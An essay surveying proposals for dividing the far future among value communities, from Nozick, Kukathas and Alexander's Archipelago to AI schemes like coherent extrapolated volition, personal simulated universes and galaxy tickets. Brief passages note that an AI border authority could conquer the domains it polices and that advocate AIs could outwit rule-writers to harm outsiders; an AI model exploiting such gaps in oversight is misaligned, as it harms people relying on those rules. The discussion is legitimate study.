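# Dividing the future among separate value communities, and preferences about what happens inside them

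## What would it mean to give each value community its own part of the future?

Some disagreements about how to live are about what a shared world should contain, so satisfying one side means disappointing the other. One proposal is to give each group its own territory, or its own share of some other resource, to run as it likes, with anyone inside free to leave. Political philosophers worked out versions of this idea for human societies. Writers on AI have since proposed that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could do something similar on a much larger scale, with galaxies or simulated worlds in place of countries.

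In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two ideologies that control the future between them. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end most wild-animal suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on everything humanity will ever reach. If victory is worth 100 to each side, defeat is worth 0, and each has an even chance, the race is worth 50 to each. The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least (such as insects that no large animal depends on), while keeping some of every species and adding robot animals and simulated wildlife that do not suffer. Tomasik guesses that each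 side might value this deal at about 60, and both would get it for certain.

Instead of making that single deal for everybody, the factions could divide the future. Tomasik thinks either would be easiest before the first self-replicating probes leave to settle other stars, when the factions could take different parts of the universe or agree on one compromise to spread everywhere. The compromise would at least stop anyone from cheating by settling more than their share.

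Division looks much better when the values in conflict can't be blended. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different deities. No act of worship honours both deities, but if Annie and Bob each have their own place, each can worship their own deity there.

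If the ecologists and the welfarists divided the future the same way, each would get half of the habitable planets. The ecologists might be delighted, since they would have far more wilderness than Earth ever held. The welfarists would have their own peaceful planets, but they object to animal suffering wherever it happens, and they would know that animals were still eating each other alive on all the other planets, possibly on many more worlds than before.

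In practice the two responses overlap. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue for one shared order in the far future, with markets under democratic government. Yet the civilization they picture includes planets that mostly govern themselves under common ground rules, and these rules get weaker the more planets they cover.

### Why the question comes up for AI

If one AI system, or one group in control of such systems, could shape the whole future, somebody would have to choose whose values that future should serve. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses the answers people give when they first hear this question. Some would have the AI promote liberal democratic values. But a little more discussion might lead them to change their definition of those values, and by then they could be stuck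 with the old one for a million years. If the ancient Greeks had chosen the AI's aim, for example, it would still be promoting glorious death in battle.

Forethought doubts that people would end up agreeing, even with superintelligent advisers. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but largely because both are useful for nearly any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, and a life of maximal pleasure differs from a life of maximally satisfied preferences. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. This is an argument from analogy that nobody has tested, but it seems enough to make planning on agreement risky.

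Goldstein and Salib point out that the best-known argument that one set of values could permanently control the future assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which they consider a strong assumption. If power stays spread out, perhaps nobody will ever divide the universe, and markets and elections will go on settling disagreements piecemeal. A scheme of division is meant for cases where somebody does get to choose, or where the parties decide to settle things in advance.

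### Extrapolated volition

Any such scheme depends on knowing what people want, and what they ask for can be a bad guide to that. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Fred's extrapolated volition, which is what he would want if he knew more, had considered more arguments and understood himself better, is to get box B. In other cases, the extrapolated volition is further from the person's actual wishes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but really just hates him, and also believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

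Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI works out the extrapolated volitions of all living humans, acts where they agree, and otherwise leaves things alone. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity can lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so the AI prevents that. People would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so it lets them eat what they like. Yudkowsky hoped for a small set of background rules that would not manage the details of individual lives. He meant CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's volition could replace.

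Leaving people alone with their pizza already divides the world in a small way, and it works because hardly anyone minds what strangers eat. The ecologists' forests are different because, if people's volitions about wild animals fail to agree, leaving things alone means leaving the animals as they are, which is what one side wanted. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) is based entirely on division and would use extrapolated volitions to build a separate utopia for each person.

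### The terms

A value community is a person or group that has a view of how life or the world should go and counts as one party in the division. The deep ecologists are one, and a hermit with unusual tastes could be another. A domain is the territory, matter, energy or computing power that a value community controls, such as a planet that the ecologists keep wild.

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014, reprinted on the site Slate Star Codex Abridged) illustrates the rules that hold between domains. In it, like-minded groups each settle their own part of a new archipelago. An exit right lets anyone inside a domain leave it for another. In the essay, a daughter of the conservative Christian community who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian can ask for a free ticket out. A floor is the minimum set of rules that every domain must obey, whatever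 its community wants. Alexander's includes a class that teaches every child about the other communities. A border authority is the body or AI system that keeps domains from attacking each other and enforces exit rights and any floor. Alexander gives that job to a united government, with an army that every community helps pay for.

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. For the ecologists and the welfarists, it is the race, which is worth 50 to each. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own values and no party worse off. The deal is a Pareto improvement over the race because it is worth 60 to each.

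Giving each party the resources it values most can leave everyone better off than splitting every kind of resource evenly. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on sharing out the cosmos, gives an example with two parties. One cares 100 times as much about all the resources near Earth, taken together, as about all the distant ones, and the other has the opposite preference. If they fail to agree, each gets half of both kinds and scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the first party instead gets everything near Earth and the second gets everything distant, each scores 100.

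The outcome of negotiations depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg, a critic of such proposals, with a warning about this. Suppose that, without an agreement, a lottery makes one person dictator of everything. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everybody else, that any other dictator would make a heaven for all, and that the hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven is good. For an ordinary person, no agreement then means a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, an average slightly below zero, so an empty universe would be better. The 1% can therefore demand all resources in return for doing no harm, and everyone else would be better off accepting. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start negotiations from such a lottery.

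### Spillovers and cross-border preferences

A spillover is a physical effect of one domain on another, such as an invasion, carbon emissions that warm all the other communities, or broadcasts that a neighbour would rather not receive. Alexander has the united government stop all of these. Because each one crosses a border, the government can detect it and block it, or make the sender pay. Goldstein and Salib are fairly optimistic about such effects in the far future, since they think most are local (a bad driver endangers the people on the same road) and better information should make them easier to tax or bargain over.

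A cross-border preference is a preference about what happens inside a domain that the holder does not control. One example is the welfarists' wish that no animal anywhere should suffer. Animals on the ecologists' planet would still suffer behind a border that let nothing out, so the wish would still be unfulfilled. Such a border could spare the welfarists the distress of hearing about the suffering, but they want the suffering itself not to happen.

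Suppose Annie and Bob each get their own part of the future. If Annie wants only to worship her own deity, this division gives her everything she wants. But if she wants everybody to worship that deity, she will be dissatisfied with Bob's part, however far away it is.

According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew an earlier version of this distinction, between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that only personal preferences should count when assigning goods and opportunities, because including external ones would be double counting. Whoever designs a system of domains could adopt Dworkin's rule and disregard cross-border preferences. That would make the job far simpler, but it would also treat the animal welfarists' central moral conviction as meddling in other people's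 affairs.

How much of a problem this is depends on how many people have such preferences and how strongly, and opinions differ. In Meaningness' *Archipelago*, which comments on Alexander's essay, David Chapman takes the main ideological obstacle to be universalism, the idea that meanings must be the same for everyone, everywhere. When a reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's utopias are intolerable to others, its author replied that such cases seem rare among the values humans actually hold, but granted that disputes over holy places are more common. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it. Such a site can go into only one domain, and the losing side's wishes for it then become cross-border preferences.

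These preferences also expose the people who hold them to threats. Forethought points out that if Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. She could carry out the threat within her own domain.

### What a scheme has to specify

Any scheme of division has to specify who gets how much, what nobody may do, and who enforces it.

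One simple way to divide the future is to give every living person an equal share. A comment under the Arbital entry suggests that a rich person might instead want shares to follow present influence, a traditionalist might want to include every human who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations. Tomasik expects power to decide the division. He argues that in a bargain, each side gets roughly what it could have expected to win in a fight, whether or not people consider that fair.

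The floor is the set of things nobody may do in any domain, so it is a common settlement within a scheme of division. It also allows parties to turn preferences about other people's domains into law. If enough of them cannot bear the thought of torture anywhere, they can ban it everywhere. The welfarists would like the floor to protect wild animals as well, but then the ecologists would have no domain worth having. Each added rule satisfies some people's wishes about other people's domains and takes something away from the communities that live there, and enough such rules would put everyone back under one settlement.

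Somebody also has to enforce these arrangements. A border authority strong enough to stop any domain from conquering its neighbours is probably strong enough to conquer them itself. If the authority is an AI, the people who build it still have to decide what aim to give it, though that aim can be much narrower. The AI has to track where the borders run, what the floor forbids and who wants to leave, but it doesn't need a view on whether a forest full of predators is a good thing.

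## How do Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander design a world of separate communities?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the best-known design for such a world in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The political theorist Chandran Kukathas offered another in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), and Scott Alexander imagined his Archipelago in 2014. All three would let communities be as strict or as strange as their members like, and rely on people being able to leave. They disagree about what should happen when a community refuses to let someone go.

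### Nozick's imagined worlds

Most of Nozick's book defends a minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In the last part, he argues that this state, though it sounds dull, is also the nearest thing to a utopia that people who disagree can share.

Nozick starts with a thought experiment. You may imagine any world you would like to live in and fill it with whomever you like, including people who have never existed. But everyone in your world then has the same power, so they can stay with you or leave for worlds they imagine themselves, and the people in those worlds can leave too. He uses "association" for a world that everyone is free to leave and "east-berlin" for one that some people may not leave.

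Nozick concludes that such a world is stable only if no smaller group of its members could all do better by going off on their own. Suppose you make yourself absolute monarch and exploit everybody else. Your subjects would be better off in the same world without you, so they all go there. They would leave behind any group, whatever its size, if they would be better off without it. Economists use a closely related idea called the core. A division of goods is in the core if no group could withdraw with its own assets and make every one of its members better off.

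Nozick argues that in a stable association everyone receives what they add to it, as workers do in the economists' model of a competitive market, unless they all agree on some other rule, such as equal shares. For example, ten farmers grow 10 sacks of grain each, and an engineer could raise that to 14 each by irrigating their fields, adding 40 sacks in all. If she demands 50, the farmers keep only 90 of the 140 sacks, less than the 100 they can grow without her, so they leave. If they offer her only 15, another world with the same kind of fields can offer 20, then another 25, and the bidding continues until she gets close to 40.

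Nozick admits that his arguments are overly simple. In the example, losing one farmer would reduce the harvest by 14 sacks, so giving all eleven people what they each add would take 180 sacks, but the harvest is only 140. He also grants that his conditions do not guarantee that a stable world exists. If a community of n people could produce n² units of welfare, equal shares would give each person n, and everyone would keep leaving for larger communities.

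You could cheat by imagining people who want nothing more than to be your slaves and so would never leave. Nozick therefore bans any world whose description, as far as you know, ensures that its inhabitants will want to live there. Without this rule, a right to leave would not protect people whose wishes someone else had designed to keep them in place. Even with the ban, the inhabitants of a stable world might all happily accept an atrocious principle, because Nozick tests only whether people would choose to stay.

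### From imagined worlds to real communities

People can't create worlds at will, so Nozick needs separate arguments for having many communities on Earth. The simplest is that people are very different. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses, Frank Sinatra, Ayn Rand, Gandhi and about thirty others, and asks what single society would be best for all of them, including whether it would have marriage, private property or one religion. He finds it incredible that such questions have one best set of answers. The argument works even if there is an objectively best kind of life for each person, as long as these lives differ enough that no one kind of community is best for all of them.

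Even if there were a single best society, someone would have to discover it. Nozick doubts that anyone could do so just by thinking, and he asks the reader to imagine a group of cavemen designing the best society for all time. He would rather let people try many communities and leave the ones they dislike, so that the better ones survive and others copy them. This assumes that people stay in a community because it suits them, but they might also stay because they can't afford to leave or don't know that there is anywhere else to go.

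The resulting arrangement, which Nozick calls the framework, is a range of communities that people can join if the members accept them, leave when they wish, and try to reshape. Communities within this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. They can ban books, restrict sex, or refuse to let a member opt out of sharing everything equally, which Nozick thinks no nation may do. His reason is that members of a small community have to face a nonconformist every day, and may own their land jointly, whereas citizens of a nation mostly just know that such people exist. That knowledge might make them very unhappy, but Nozick thinks it doesn't violate their rights.

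So cross-border preferences have no legal force here. Nozick sorts utopians by how they would act on such preferences. Existential utopians are satisfied if their own kind of community exists. Missionary utopians want everyone to join theirs, but only through persuasion. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone in, so they reject the framework, and Nozick replies that you can't satisfy everybody. That seems a reasonable answer to someone who can't stand how other adults choose to live. It fits the animal welfarists badly, since they want to help animals that never chose the ecologists' planet and can't leave it, and don't particularly want the ecologists to join them.

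Real communities also differ from imagined worlds in ways that call for a government. They can attack each other, moving between them and learning about them cost money, and some will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick has a central authority prevent invasions, settle disputes between communities and enforce each person's right to leave. He identifies this whole arrangement with the minimal state.

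Nozick doesn't settle whether someone may leave after her community has paid for her education on the understanding that she would work there, or after she has committed a crime that it wants to punish. He also leaves open how children will learn about other ways of life when their parents may not want them to hear, for example, about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. People who joined a community decades ago also can't avoid rules that changed after they joined by choosing not to join. Nozick suggests that people write compensation for such changes into the contract when they enter, so that they have money to leave with.

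### Kukathas and the case for leaving illiberal communities alone

Kukathas bases his society on freedom of association. People may live with anyone who will have them, on terms they accept, and may leave when they no longer accept those terms. He gives individuals no other basic protection against their own communities.

Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, compares Kukathas with Will Kymlicka, another theorist of minority cultures. Kymlicka bases toleration on individuals' freedom to question and challenge their communities, so he would not extend it to a community that restricts religious freedom or denies girls an education. Kukathas puts toleration first because it respects conscience and keeps the peace, so he would leave such communities alone.

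In *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas opposes adding more rules, even ones that could protect many people. He argues that when people disagree about morality, holding every group to a moral standard means holding them to the standard of whoever is dominant. The political philosopher Brian Barry, for instance, wants the state to take charge of education so that religious communities can't teach children implausible beliefs, and to stop communities from penalising members who leave. Kukathas would tolerate both the teaching and the penalties. He also refuses minority groups the subsidies and special legal protection that Kymlicka would give them, so a community that can't keep its members may die out.

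A right to leave is itself a moral standard. A community that thinks daughters belong to their fathers rejects it, so somebody would have to impose it. Kukathas (2009) accepts the consequences in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, where he imagines two societies that both forbid anyone to start using force. In the Union of Liberty, the ban protects every individual, so outsiders may enter a community to free someone it holds against her will. In the Federation of Liberty, the ban applies only between communities, so a community may keep its members in ignorance, stop them from leaving or even enslave them. Its neighbours may broadcast messages to the people inside, but it may jam the signal. A prisoner could perhaps appoint outside agents to rescue her, but they may not force their way in to ask whether anybody wants rescuing. If she escapes on her own, nobody has to send her back.

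Kukathas chooses the Federation. The Union needs a court with the final word on what liberty requires, and he expects the most powerful groups to capture that court and use it against dissenters. He points out that the United States combined a remarkably libertarian constitution with slavery, and that Lincoln would rather have kept slavery than see the Union fall. But this history also counts against him, because the Union ended slavery by winning a war, and nobody in the Federation could go to war for that reason.

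Kukathas admits that the choice is not a happy one. Lester replies in *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's 'Two Constructions of Libertarianism'* that the Federation isn't libertarian even on a basic understanding of liberty, and that a monopoly legal system isn't inevitable. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but doubt that his theory achieves it.

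### What Alexander's united government does

Alexander also lets communities be illiberal, but he gives his border authority far more to do. In the text on Slate Star Codex Abridged, a wizard hands out maps of an undiscovered archipelago and offers a free ship to any group of like-minded friends big enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Most colonies have a charter, and only people who agree with it are supposed to enter. The charter can set up an absolute monarchy or a direct democracy. One colony bans all sexual deviancy, and another, made up of dieters, outlaws open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge.

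The colonies then form the united government, which Alexander calls UniGov. Its army deals with invaders and with any community that refuses to stop a spillover such as carbon emissions. Each community decides how much outside information it wants, so nobody may import televisions into a colony that has given up modern technology.

UniGov's embassies give a free flight out to anybody who asks. If a community tries to stop someone from leaving, threatens their family or puts even slight pressure on them to stay, UniGov burns its city and salts its fields. Alexander admits that this is not enough for children, who may be too young to know that they can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray their parents. So UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends its own teachers to give the compulsory class about other communities. The class starts with the capital, which accepts anyone,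 and ends with the offer of a ship to anyone who can gather enough people to found a new community.

Taxes pose a problem because parents might move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children have grown up. Communities can turn away obvious freeloaders, and Alexander suggests that UniGov could make the others keep paying extra tax to the community they left. But a lesbian who escaped from the Christian colony would then have to send it money, so he proposes that UniGov might keep the extra tax instead. She would no longer be funding the people who oppressed her, but she would still pay extra tax because she left.

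Alexander expects the free flights to help even people who never use them. If workers can leave for the communally owned factory down the road, their employer has to treat the remaining ones better. Like the bidding for the engineer, this works for people whom the community would miss, but does much less for the old, the sick or anyone else whom the others would be glad to see go.

### Where the designs differ

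The three designs differ in how they treat a woman whose community has locked her up to stop her leaving. In Alexander's world, an army comes to free her. In Nozick's, the central authority frees her, though it may first have to work out whether she owes anything for her education. In Kukathas's Federation, nobody is obliged to free her, and nobody is allowed to unless she can appoint them to act for her. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that Kukathas clearly sympathizes with some forms of anarchism, although he does not rule out every role for the state.

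Kukathas would ask Nozick and Alexander who controls the central army. Nozick openly sets the question aside because he has nothing to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances. Alexander imagines that the communities are extraordinarily patriotic about UniGov, and hostile to each other only in the way that Democrats and Republicans are. Neither explains what would happen if the army's generals took a side. Kukathas avoids that danger by having no central army, but he accepts that some communities in the Federation may be enormously powerful, and a weak community may have just as much reason to fear a strong neighbour.

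They also differ on the minimum protections individuals should have. For Nozick nearly everything depends on consent, and he even thinks a free system would allow a man to sell himself into slavery. Kukathas doubts that such a contract could bind anyone, since the man would keep his right to stop working and would owe the buyer only compensation. Yet somebody whose community enslaved him by force would be much better off in Nozick's world, where a central authority would enforce his right to leave.

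Consent can't justify how a community treats its children, because they never agreed to its charter. Of the three, only Alexander includes specific protections for children in his design. These protections require UniGov to decide which ways of raising a child are unacceptable and what a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" contains. Kukathas could fairly object that this amounts to imposing the dominant group's morality. But a child's right to leave is worth very little if her parents are allowed to keep her from learning about it, so Alexander's position seems stronger here.

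None of the three says much about how large a share each community should get. Nozick forbids the state to redistribute between communities. In Kukathas's Federation, no community can claim anything from the others just because it is a group. Alexander mostly relies on the ships, though in a passage on race he adds taxes on wealthier communities to benefit poorer ones, and some kind of reparations for black communities that start with less. The question is easy to neglect while land is free, because a group that wants more can sail on and take it.

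### What if there is no empty land?

Alexander admits that the real world has no spare archipelago. In his story, free land lets a group start afresh without evicting anyone and gives people who leave somewhere to go, while the sea keeps neighbours out of each other's way. On Meaningness, David Chapman concludes that communities without islands of their own would need an overarching government to stop them from interfering with each other. With less room, that government would have more to do, and it would matter more who ran it.

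Even with free land, founding a community or moving to one would be hard. Alexander observes that Americans can already move to any of fifty states with different laws, or without too much trouble to Canada, but hardly any do so for political reasons. They have homes, jobs, friends and families where they are. The blogger Sarah Constantin adds that cities, companies, languages and technical standards have advantages that depend on many people sharing them. People who secede may be free, she writes, but they will also be "poor, provincial, and vulnerable". In her view, leaving a big institution is easy only for people who don't need one or who have another big one to go to. Nozick notes that too few people may want a particular kind of community to keep it going, so people with very unusual tastes may have no community to join however much land there is.

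Some readers conclude that the Archipelago has no implications for politics in this world. Alexander's happy result depends on the wizard, ships, islands and well-behaved government together, and if one is removed, there is no particular reason to expect the others to work as before.

Kukathas faces the same complaint, and concedes in *The Liberal Archipelago* that it might seem quixotic to devote a whole book to a world that can never be. He replies that the modern state is only one way of organising people, and that the longing for social unity has led to horrifying outcomes, especially in the twentieth century. These are good reasons to be suspicious of the present arrangement, but they don't show that separate communities would do better.

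Nozick replies more convincingly by comparing the options that actually exist. With a limited number of communities, many people will not find one that fits them exactly, but more will get close to the life they want than if there were only one kind. This requires variety and some freedom to move, but not empty land. Alexander similarly argues for becoming more like the Archipelago "on the margin". His example is a conservative Christian law school in Canada, which a province did not want to accredit because of rules such as a ban on sex before marriage. He would let it open, since students who dislike the rules can choose from dozens of other law schools. He also thinks the internet already lets people choose most of their company without moving house. Constantin describes how large societies can allow this kind of choice by keeping a few firm rules for everybody, leaving the rest to local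 custom, and letting each group keep using the common roads and markets.

Small steps can still go wrong. Nozick warns that when some conditions of an ideal can't be met, meeting as many of the others as possible may be worse than staying well away from it. Racial segregation in the American South is an example. No neutral authority protected the separate black communities, and in Alexander's account white people kept their distance only until they wanted something, then walked in and took it. He believes separation would have worked much better if black people had had a legal right to get away and be left alone, if white people had not controlled the division of resources, and if a strong central government had stopped every attack. If he is right, a weaker community needs protection and resources before it separates, because otherwise its stronger neighbor can ignore the border and rob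 it more easily.

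## How would an AI divide the future among different values?

Scott Alexander imagined a wizard who gave communities islands to settle. Writers on AI have since proposed schemes in which technology provides the new land, either by simulating it or by reaching other galaxies. The schemes differ on whether to give shares to people or to kinds of values, and on how much the AI should do after distributing them.

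### A private world for everyone

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes giving each person their own simulated universe, so that different people's values don't have to be combined. He splits the task of making a superintelligence serve everyone into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes the first and last will be solved, but thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. He cites economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

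People receive computing power. A superintelligent AI uses it to run a simulated universe for each person and keeps adjusting that universe to their extrapolated volition. They can be a king, a slave or a villain there, and they can undo things they regret. They could move in as software copies of their minds, or keep their bodies, which robots would look after while they experienced the simulation. The other characters could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but feel nothing, so a user could sack a city without hurting anyone.

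Two people who accept a common set of values could share a universe, but it would suit each of them less well than a private one, so Yampolskiy gives them a "divorce" option. Leaving is an unusually good option here because anyone who leaves can have a whole universe that fits them.

Another superintelligence would run what Yampolskiy calls base reality, the physical world where the computers are, and divide resources among the simulations. He says one advantage of the scheme is that a failure of the AI would harm only a simulated universe and not humanity. That may be true of the AI in charge of one person's universe, but if the AI in charge of the computers failed, everyone would suffer at once. Yampolskiy lists that AI among the scheme's weak points, along with people who might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world.

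He also writes that the scheme is strictly better than a single compromise for everyone except those who want it to serve other people worse. A bully who wants his real enemies to be miserable, for example, won't be content with simulated ones. But this exception seems too narrow, because many people who wish nobody any harm also want things that a private simulation can't give them. A doctor may want to cure real patients, and a mother may want visits from her real son, who might rather stay in his own universe. Yampolskiy suggests making people forget that they are in a simulation, so that they aren't distressed by feeling that nothing around them is real. The doctor would then wrongly believe that she was curing real people.

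In Roko's scheme of separate utopias, everyone gets an AI that represents their interests and builds their utopia. People control places that don't overlap, such as a private volcano lair. Some baseline rules apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and rules against using a utopia as a weapon. Roko leaves the details open and suggests that they could be settled in an AI-assisted negotiation when the scheme begins.

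Advocates may create new people to live in a utopia, provided that these people would enthusiastically consent to being created and that nobody tortures them. Roko expects most people to want such company, with themselves at the top of the social hierarchy. In his example, a lonely man fills his volcano lair with catgirls who agree to be his concubines, although they have no other men to meet and no other purpose in life. Nozick banned imagined worlds whose inhabitants were sure to want to stay, and this looks like such a world. Roko points out that under a ban the man might play video games alone in his lair, and the catgirls would lose lives they would have enjoyed. So Roko would settle for informed consent, perhaps with a test of how much of their lives the created people spend miserable. Consent means little when somebody has designed the person who gives it, so the created people would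 have to rely mostly on the test for protection.

The AIs that enforce the rules would often work against the advocates, which Roko compares to the tension between police and self-interested citizens. Isolation should help, because most crimes happen between people who are close to each other, and very few people pursue vendettas on other continents. Thomas Cederborg, who warned about the dictator lottery, objects that an advocate cleverer than the people who wrote the rules could hurt outsiders without breaking any of them. Roko suggests several remedies, including keeping utopias ignorant of each other and letting people give up resources to stop something in someone else's utopia. Roko still expects people to haggle over what rights they have in each other's utopias, and admits to having no fully satisfactory answer.

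### Ordinary values near Earth, strange ones far away

*Stratified Utopia*, Cleo Nardo's essay from October 2025, gives shares of the future to kinds of values, because one person can have values that call for very different worlds. Nardo likes partying at the weekend and wants to raise children, but also wants to maximise total well-being, and a universe with as much well-being as possible would have no room for Nardo's parties. These values mostly depend on different resources. The ordinary ones (Nardo calls them "mundane") concern life on and around Earth in the near future, and hardly depend on how many galaxies people settle. The exotic ones require as much matter and energy as possible, but can still be satisfied if reaching those resources takes billions of years. Nardo thinks each kind could be about 99% satisfied if nearby resources went to ordinary values and distant ones to exotic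 values.

The essay sketches ten layers around Earth. The innermost is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty, where people still drive to school and work ordinary jobs. In the next layers, people have better governments, then lives that last for centuries, then material abundance. Further out, people have redesigned their bodies or replaced them with machines, and beyond that they live entirely in simulations. The outer layers contain minds that aren't human in any meaningful sense, and then whatever has the highest welfare, which might be vast numbers of tiny minds in constant euphoria or one gigantic mind. The outermost layer may contain nobody, only matter in whatever arrangement best fits humanity's idealised values. Nardo asks readers not to take these descriptions too seriously.

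An AI could also make the same division by time, with ordinary values applying for the first million years and exotic values everywhere after that. Nardo prefers to divide space, partly because the people on Earth would then never face a deadline.

Stranger values don't always belong farther from Earth, though. Nardo was asked whether somebody who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, and replied that this seemed a plausible bargain, unless the neighbours didn't mind living next to immortal robots. A person might want a machine body but care deeply about living near the real, historical Earth. Another might have fairly conventional values but want them realised on an enormous scale, with happy, recognisably human people in distant superclusters. One reader also doubted that people who care about happy minds would give up most of the universe to matter that nobody experiences.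 If that reader is right, people with rival exotic values would have to divide the outer layers again.

The inner layers also raise a problem of fairness, because the people there would live worse lives by most standards, and Nardo would keep them from knowing about the outer layers. To make up for this, they could move outward when they die if they would endorse that on reflection, while someone who believes death should be final would die permanently.

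Nardo says much less than Yampolskiy or Roko about what an AI would do. Nardo's argument has four premises. The first, which Nardo gives a 75% chance, is that markets, bargaining and several other ways of dividing resources would all tend to produce the layers, since each gives resources to whoever values them most. The second, at 50%, is that ordinary and exotic values will both have substantial influence when the division happens. The third, at 45%, is that ordinary values will still mainly concern what is near. The fourth, at 30%, is that the arrangement will last. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%.

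Nardo calls the multiplication naive and the numbers easy to change. A critic objected that Nardo started with an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it, and Nardo accepted this as fair. The 5% is an estimate of what will happen, and somebody who could choose the future might improve those odds. A superintelligence instructed to set up and protect the layers could make the first and last premises much more likely, but it couldn't do the same for the third without changing what people want.

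### Tickets to the galaxies

Other proposals give galaxies directly to people. *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes a story in which humanity agrees on a division before anyone leaves the solar system. People leave alone every galaxy with at least a 1% chance of developing advanced life on its own, which protects a third of the galaxies they could affect. They divide the rest equally among the twelve billion people on Earth, so each person gets about one eighteen-billionth of the total.

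The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) also begins with shares for everyone, but lets people sell them. The scenario, presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe a possible aftermath in which delegates with superintelligent advisers negotiate a treaty about space, and everyone receives tickets worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of everything humanity can ever reach. Holders can trade the tickets for property on Earth. The supplement considers making holders wait before selling, but calls even this somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources gradually, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Under another plan, 10% of the resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically.

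The AIs keep some duties after the treaty. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star system might have to carry a superintelligence that stops the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea further. Slavery and torture are also forbidden everywhere in the scenario. According to the supplement, advanced AI might need to think hard about where the limits of these rules lie. Someone would have to decide, for example, what counts as a negative experience, and whether a painful one is acceptable when a very good life depends on it.

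In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, a reader asked why the delegates would stop there. If their AIs can work out what torture is, they can probably also work out what an ideal civilisation would look like, and the delegates could ask them before signing anything. The scenario's side replied that the AIs might well be able to solve nearly all such problems, and that letting them do so is basically right. The treaty is there to give readers something concrete. But they also conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. If it doesn't, the delegates will have to settle the floor using their own judgement, and their mistakes could spread to every galaxy.

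Equal shares also give territory to people whom others would rather keep out. Another reader didn't want large parts of the universe to go to religious fundamentalists or secular fanatics, and thought that bans on slavery and torture were far from enough to solve this. Someone replied that the obvious alternative is an all-out war of ideas over the future, and that agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than wars of religion did. They also doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep their dogma for more than a couple of thousand years.

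This last hope seems shaky. As another participant pointed out, believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and the practice could spread as people competed to look devout. The defender of live and let live agreed that some of this would happen, but expected it to affect only a small part of the universe, and suggested a global rule that nobody may commit themselves forever without some awareness of what they are giving up. This rule would add substantially to the floor. Someone would first have to explain the alternatives to the believers, which is the job Alexander gives to UniGov's teachers.

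### Should people be able to sell their share?

If people can sell their tickets, those who are rich when superintelligence arrives can buy other people's galaxies and keep them forever. *AI 2040* acknowledges this, but considers it tolerable in a future where even the poorest are rich by 2026 standards. One critic thinks the real future will probably go much worse and would be grateful for this one, but still objects to the permanent inequality.

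The critic mainly argues that having more galaxies would let a person live longer. A second mansion adds little to a person's life, but a mind needs usable energy to keep running, and a thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much of it as one. Someone with a single galaxy would live for an extremely long time, but only about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade. This assumes that the rich would use their galaxies to live longer and that nobody finds a way around the second law of thermodynamics. The critic adds that poor people in rich countries no longer die of mass famine, but some still die because they can't afford medicine or a home.

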